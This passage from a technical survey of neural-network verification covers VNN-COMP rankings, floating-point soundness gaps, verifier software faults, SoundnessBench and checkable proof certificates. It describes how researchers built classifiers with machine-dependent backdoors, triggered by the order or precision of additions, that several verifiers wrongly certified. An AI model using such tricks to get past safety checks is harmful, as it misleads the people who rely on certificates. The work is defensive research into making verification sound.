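Each dataset has 2,500 problems. MN-BaB adds constraints on groups of neurons to branch and bound, and BaDNB is the search built around Lagrangian decomposition. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN solved the most problems, but removing it would lose none, because at least one of the other two tools also solved each of those problems. Marginal contribution, the number of problems lost by removing a tool, therefore undervalues a strong tool whose results overlap with others'. König also computes the Shapley value, which averages a tool's contribution over every order of adding the tools to the set. By this measure, α,β-CROWN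 is the most valuable of the three on MNIST, and BaDNB is the most valuable on CIFAR-10.

BaDNB's large lead on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from finding counterexamples rather than from its dual bound. Of the 2,364 CIFAR-10 problems that at least one of these tools solved, 2,262 were solved by a counterexample and only 102 by a proof. BaDNB solved 504 more problems than α,β-CROWN, so counterexamples account for at least 402 of that lead. On MNIST, where 94% of the solved problems were solved by a proof, BaDNB came last by a wide margin.

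Software limits also account for some of the complementarity. Neurify, a CPU-based verifier, failed on many MNIST networks because it could not read their input format. The gain from combining tools was modest. When König split the one-hour time budget between the two best CPU-based verifiers, the number of problems solved rose from 1,799 to 1,817 on MNIST and from 915 to 963 on CIFAR-10.

König tested the verifiers with their default settings, as someone would who downloads a tool and runs it unchanged. In the competition, by contrast, developers see the benchmarks in advance and tune their tools to them. The tools in König's study are several years old, so its ranking may no longer hold.

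### What a ranking of whole tools leaves open

VNN-COMP scores whole tools, so it doesn't measure how much each component contributes. The two leading tools both combine optimized dual bounds, branch and bound, and a MILP solver, and no two entries differ in only one of these. α,β-CROWN needs its commercial solver only for certain benchmarks, but the scores don't show how many proofs depended on it. SuperSimple partly isolates the effect of the bounds, but α,β-CROWN adds cuts, clipping, a solver, tuning and a graphics card as well as search. The 797 additional proofs on the corrected set of benchmarks are the combined result of all these additions.

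The rankings also leave out methods that nobody entered, such as Hybrid MILP, which did best on deep, fully connected digit classifiers. The most similar networks in the 2026 competition are those in the CORA benchmark, which have seven layers of 250 neurons. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each left 28 of the benchmark's 180 tasks unsolved. Computing exact bounds on inner neurons might settle some of these, but probably not within the 30-second time limit.

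Attributing a gain to one component takes an experiment that changes only that component. The comparison of β-CROWN with a linear-programming solver came close, since both used the same branching rule, but they ran on different hardware. A more recent example is *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), which adds a single component to α,β-CROWN. During the search, this component keeps a graph of logical implications in a SAT solver and tightens bounds with single α-CROWN passes.

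The addition increased the number of properties proved and reduced the average time on four CIFAR and TinyImageNet benchmarks, with networks of 14 to 32 million parameters. It took 0.2% to 6% of the running time. α,β-CROWN's initial attack had already found every counterexample, so the whole improvement came from proofs.

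## Rounding errors, software faults and checkable certificates

The proofs counted in the competition are program outputs, and a program can report a false property as proved even when its theory is sound. The theory usually describes a network that computes with real numbers, but the verifier and the deployed network usually compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits. The verifier's code may also contain mistakes.

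### Real-number proofs and floating-point networks

Single precision keeps 24 significant binary digits and double precision keeps 53. Each addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions can change a sum. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 when computed from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, but subtracting first gives 1. In double precision, both orders give 1.

Rounding error does not affect the robustness proof for the small network. The proved margin is 0.5, and single-precision rounding changes it by less than one millionth because the network's numbers stay below 5. Rounding matters when the proved margin is close to zero or the network has very large weights.

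An attacker can choose such weights. For example, they could add 5·(d − 1) to the small network's margin and have the network compute d as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In real arithmetic d is 1, so the extra term is zero and the proof remains correct. On a single-precision machine that works from left to right, d is 0, so the machine computes a different function from the one the proof covers, and the margin is at most −0.5 at every input.

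### Tolerances inside the verifier

Linear-programming and MILP solvers also round, and they accept small constraint violations, which can make a bound too high. When neuron a is on, the bound of 0.5 uses weight 2 on the top edge of neuron b's triangle and weight 2 on x₁ ≤ 1. If a solver returns 1.99 for the first weight and treats the difference as within its tolerance, it reports 4.5 − 1.99 − 2 = 0.51, which is above the true worst case.

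If the output bias were 3.995 instead of 4.5, the true worst case would be −0.005, but the solver would report a bound of 0.005, so it would certify a network that has a counterexample. Real tolerances are much smaller than 0.01, but large weights can magnify their effect.

Zombori and colleagues exploited this weakness in 2021 with a network that triggers numerical errors in a verifier's MILP solver. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard considered attackers who can only choose inputs to a fixed network and attackers who can also supply the network. They concluded that a verifier that doesn't model floating-point arithmetic correctly or conservatively gives no safety guarantee against either.

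### Backdoors that depend on the machine

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited the difference between the real-number network and the deployed one. They added neurons that compute sums like d to a digit classifier that Wong and Kolter had trained to be robust. A change in such a sum switches on a backdoor that alters the predicted class. Test accuracy was 98.11% with the backdoor off and 0.11% with it on.

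One pair of networks behaves differently depending on the machine's precision, and three others depending on the order of additions. With the same weights and images, one of these three had an accuracy of 0.11% when PyTorch processed one image at a time on a graphics card, and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

Szász and colleagues then ran verifiers on the first 100 test images. A verifier caught a backdoor if it certified none of them. The last column is the attack by Zombori and colleagues:

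| Verifier | Precision | Order, easy | Order, medium | Order, hard | Solver errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN (64-bit), GCP-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| DeepPoly, DeepZ | missed | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| RefinePoly | missed | caught | caught | missed | missed |

RefinePoly adds a MILP solver to DeepPoly, and the solver made it vulnerable to an attack that DeepPoly resists. The precision attack and the hard order attack worked on every verifier tested. The hard order attack adds 512 ones, then adds and subtracts 2⁵³. A verifier that adds in the usual order gets 512 with no rounding error, but if 2⁵³ comes first, rounding removes each 1 and the result is 0.

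The hard backdoor did not switch on in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so this failure is possible but unobserved. The other backdoors did switch on. All of these networks were built to deceive, so the results don't measure how often rounding invalidates certificates for ordinary networks.

### Defences against rounding

The standard defence inside a verifier is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the interval contains the real-number result. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval also contains the deployed network's result if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed network. If the order is unknown or varies between runs, outward rounding doesn't guarantee this. Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help either, because it only brings the analysis closer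 to the real-number network.

Outward rounding can also be slow. PyRAT supports it only on CPUs, because its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which offers no control over rounding. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) ran PyRAT on nine problems from SAT ReLU, a benchmark with known answers. With outward rounding, PyRAT solved one problem within the five-minute limit. On a GPU without outward rounding, it gave answers for three, but wrongly reported two of them as proved.

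α,β-CROWN also gave false proofs on two of the nine problems when Tsao and Talbot turned off its attacks. It had made no errors on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where it used attacks and a MILP solver. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to floating-point arithmetic but did not isolate the cause. The benchmark is unusually sensitive, because its counterexamples must make one output exactly zero, and a tiny rounding error can exclude them. Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, uses outward rounding on a graphics card and made no errors, but it solved only two of the nine problems, both by finding a counterexample.

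Another defence is to require a safety margin. If rounding can change the deployed margin by at most η, a bound above η proved in real arithmetic also certifies the deployed network. For a sum of n numbers in single precision, the error is at most (n − 1)·2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, regardless of the order in which they are added. For d this gives about 4, so the altered small network would need a proved margin above 20, and a verifier using this rule would not certify it. The allowance is easy to compute, but it accumulates from layer to layer and may become too large to be useful. Computing it also requires knowing the lowest precision the machine will use.

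The remaining option is to change or restrict the deployed arithmetic. Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks, which avoid floating-point numbers. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known bound. For floating-point networks, they expect a verifier to need strong assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed order of operations.

### Hidden counterexamples

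Ordinary programming mistakes can cause much larger errors than rounding. These mistakes are hard to notice on difficult problems, where nobody knows the right answer. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides problems with known counterexamples that attacks rarely find.

The benchmark's networks were trained to misclassify a counterexample chosen in advance near the edge of each ball, and to classify correctly the points that an attack found elsewhere in the ball. The training loss requires only a small error at the chosen point, because a large one would make the point easier to find. Adversarial training on the latest attack alone tended to undo earlier progress, so the program kept the attack points from the last 300 rounds. The benchmark has 26 small networks and 206 counterexamples that survived two strong attacks. It also includes problems without a planted counterexample,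 so that developers can't assume every property is false.

Three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on networks with average pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its mean. The fault was in auto_LiRPA, a bound-propagation library that both tools use. Its code was written for windows that don't overlap and gave wrong bounds when they did. Its developers fixed the fault after receiving the test cases.

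The 2023 version of Marabou, a verifier built on the simplex method, gave false proofs on 29 of the 30 hidden counterexamples in one tanh network and two vision transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but the cause is unknown. PyRAT made no errors on the networks it supports. No tool gave a false proof on the fully connected networks or the ReLU networks with only convolutional and fully connected layers. The faults therefore appeared in less common operations, which fewer people had tested.

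The pooling fault also shows why agreement between verifiers is weak evidence that their results are correct. Two tools that share a library can produce the same wrong result, and the competition's usual check can miss it because it compares tools with one another.

A correct bound can also certify a different property from the one intended. In *FOCUSBRANCH*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) certify networks against changes of any size to a few pixels. They note that auto_LiRPA's bound for such changes counts individual numbers in the image, while theirs counts whole pixels. A color pixel has three numbers, so a certificate for three changed numbers covers any change to one pixel but not every change to three. Their method sends its hardest cases to a MILP solver, so their soundness theorem also assumes that the solver is sound.

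### Incorrect answers in the competition

VNN-COMP settles disagreements in favor of a tool that produces a valid counterexample. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, which could turn a true property into a false one. One tool could then correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the relaxed version.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes a stricter check. The input must satisfy the property's limits exactly, and the organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample overrules any claimed proof. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count against other tools. The organizers acknowledge that their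 reference run is a floating-point computation, so borderline cases depend on the software they chose.

They counted these incorrect answers and missing counterexamples:

| Tool | Count |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Agate's developer reports that a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid even when the search had worked, so the counts do not measure how many proofs were false.

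A low count of incorrect results doesn't show that a tool is sound either. SobolBox samples inputs, optimizes from the most promising ones, and reports a property as proved when it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition nevertheless credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and recorded only two incorrect results. Its answers may be right, but the scoring doesn't distinguish them from real proofs.

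The competition includes a version of SoundnessBench to catch such cases. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every task in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so any claimed proof indicated a bug. The benchmark tests tools only on the operations it includes, and the 2026 version uses just two networks. The organizers eventually want to require tools to submit proofs that others can check.

### Checking a bound without trusting the solver

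Dual bounds suit this goal well because, by weak duality, any admissible multipliers give a valid bound. A checker only has to evaluate the dual objective at those multipliers, however the solver found them.

The small network's proof has two cases: m ≥ 2.5 − 2x₁ when a ≥ 0, and m ≥ 2.5 − b when a ≤ 0. Let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of neurons a and b, so that m = 4.5 − y₁ − 2y₂. The complete certificate is a pair of identities:

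- a ≥ 0: m − 0.5 = (a − y₁) + 2·(b/2 + 1 − y₂) + 2·(1 − x₁)
- a ≤ 0: m − 0.5 = (0 − y₁) + 2·(b/2 + 1 − y₂) + (1 − x₁) + (1 + x₂)

In each case the first bracket is zero and the others are never negative, so the margin is at least 0.5. The checker expands both sides and compares coefficients. It also confirms that the weights are not negative, that b lies between −2 and 2, and that the two cases cover every input. In a deeper network, the limits on inner neurons need their own certificates.

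The checker can also tolerate rounding in the weights. If the solver returns 1.99 instead of 2 for neuron b's top edge in the first case, the two sides no longer match exactly. The difference leaves

m ≥ 0.51 − 0.01·y₂ + 0.005·b.

Since y₂ is at most 2 and b is at least −2, the margin is at least 0.48. The solver ignored the mismatch and incorrectly reported 0.51. The checker accounts for the mismatch and gets a slightly looser but valid bound.

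*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a checker that uses exact fractions, so it doesn't depend on a solver's tolerances. Its running time is linear in the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) takes the same approach and attaches a certificate to each step of bound propagation, so the certificates combine as the search continues.

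### Farkas certificates and proof trees

Many exact verifiers check whether any input makes the margin zero or negative. By Farkas' lemma, a set of linear constraints has no solution exactly when some weighted combination of them is a contradiction. The weights are called a Farkas certificate. In the small network, adding the constraint m ≤ 0 to either case gives the contradiction 0 ≥ m ≥ 0.5, so the multipliers that prove a positive bound also prove that no counterexample exists.

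Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added such certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. The proof is a tree that mirrors the search. Each inner node records a split, and each final case stores a vector of weights for the network's linear equations. The weighted sum of these equations must equal zero, so the case is impossible if the sum's largest possible value within the variables' limits is negative. An inaccurate vector may fail this test, but under exact arithmetic it can't pass unless the case is impossible.

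A search may tighten bounds thousands of times, and storing a proof of every change would take too much memory, so Marabou keeps one vector for each current bound and updates it when the bound changes. Some deductions don't follow from linear equations alone. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its pre-activation is also at most 5. The proof records each of these deductions as a lemma and includes the rule that justifies it. The checker accepts only rules on an agreed list.

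Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 problems from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Marabou proved 113 properties, in proofs with more than 1.46 million final cases, or about 13,000 per property. The checker rejected 77 of these cases, which affected 16 properties. An independent solver, cvc5, then confirmed that all 77 were impossible, in under 20 seconds each, so Marabou's conclusions were right even though some of its certificates were wrong.

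Producing proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them took less time than solving the original problems. However, the 5.7% doesn't include the slowdown from turning off the bound-propagation methods that could not yet produce proofs.

### Proof size and what remains to trust

The size of a proof depends heavily on the number of splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that recording a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks. No method can guarantee short proofs for every robust network unless NP = coNP, and whether they are equal is a major open question. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) therefore studies ways to shrink proofs after the search.

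Fast branch and bound makes checkable certificates harder to produce. β-CROWN's better search averaged 208,018 branches per property, and storing 10,000 four-byte multipliers for each branch would take about 8 gigabytes. A program could store only the splits, but the checker would then have to recompute the multipliers, repeating much of the verifier's work. NeuralSAT's developers are among those working on proofs for this kind of verifier.

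The checker may also contain mistakes. Isac and colleagues trust theirs because it is much simpler than a verifier and avoids division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) uses a proof assistant to establish that the core of its checker is sound. A separate step converts Marabou's vectors into the form this checker needs. A mistake in this step could make the checker reject a valid proof but not accept an invalid one.

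The constraints must also describe the right network. Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording the proof, so checking the proof would not catch an error in that step. Reading the network file can also introduce errors. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses this by running the network and computing its bounds from the same description inside the proof assistant Lean. The robustness claim then becomes a formal theorem in Lean.

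Even with a perfect checker, a certificate that holds in real arithmetic can fail in floating-point arithmetic. The small network with the extra term 5·(d − 1) has a correct certificate in exact fractions, but a single-precision machine running it can still misclassify every input. For the certificate to cover that machine, the certified property has to require a margin larger than the machine's rounding error.
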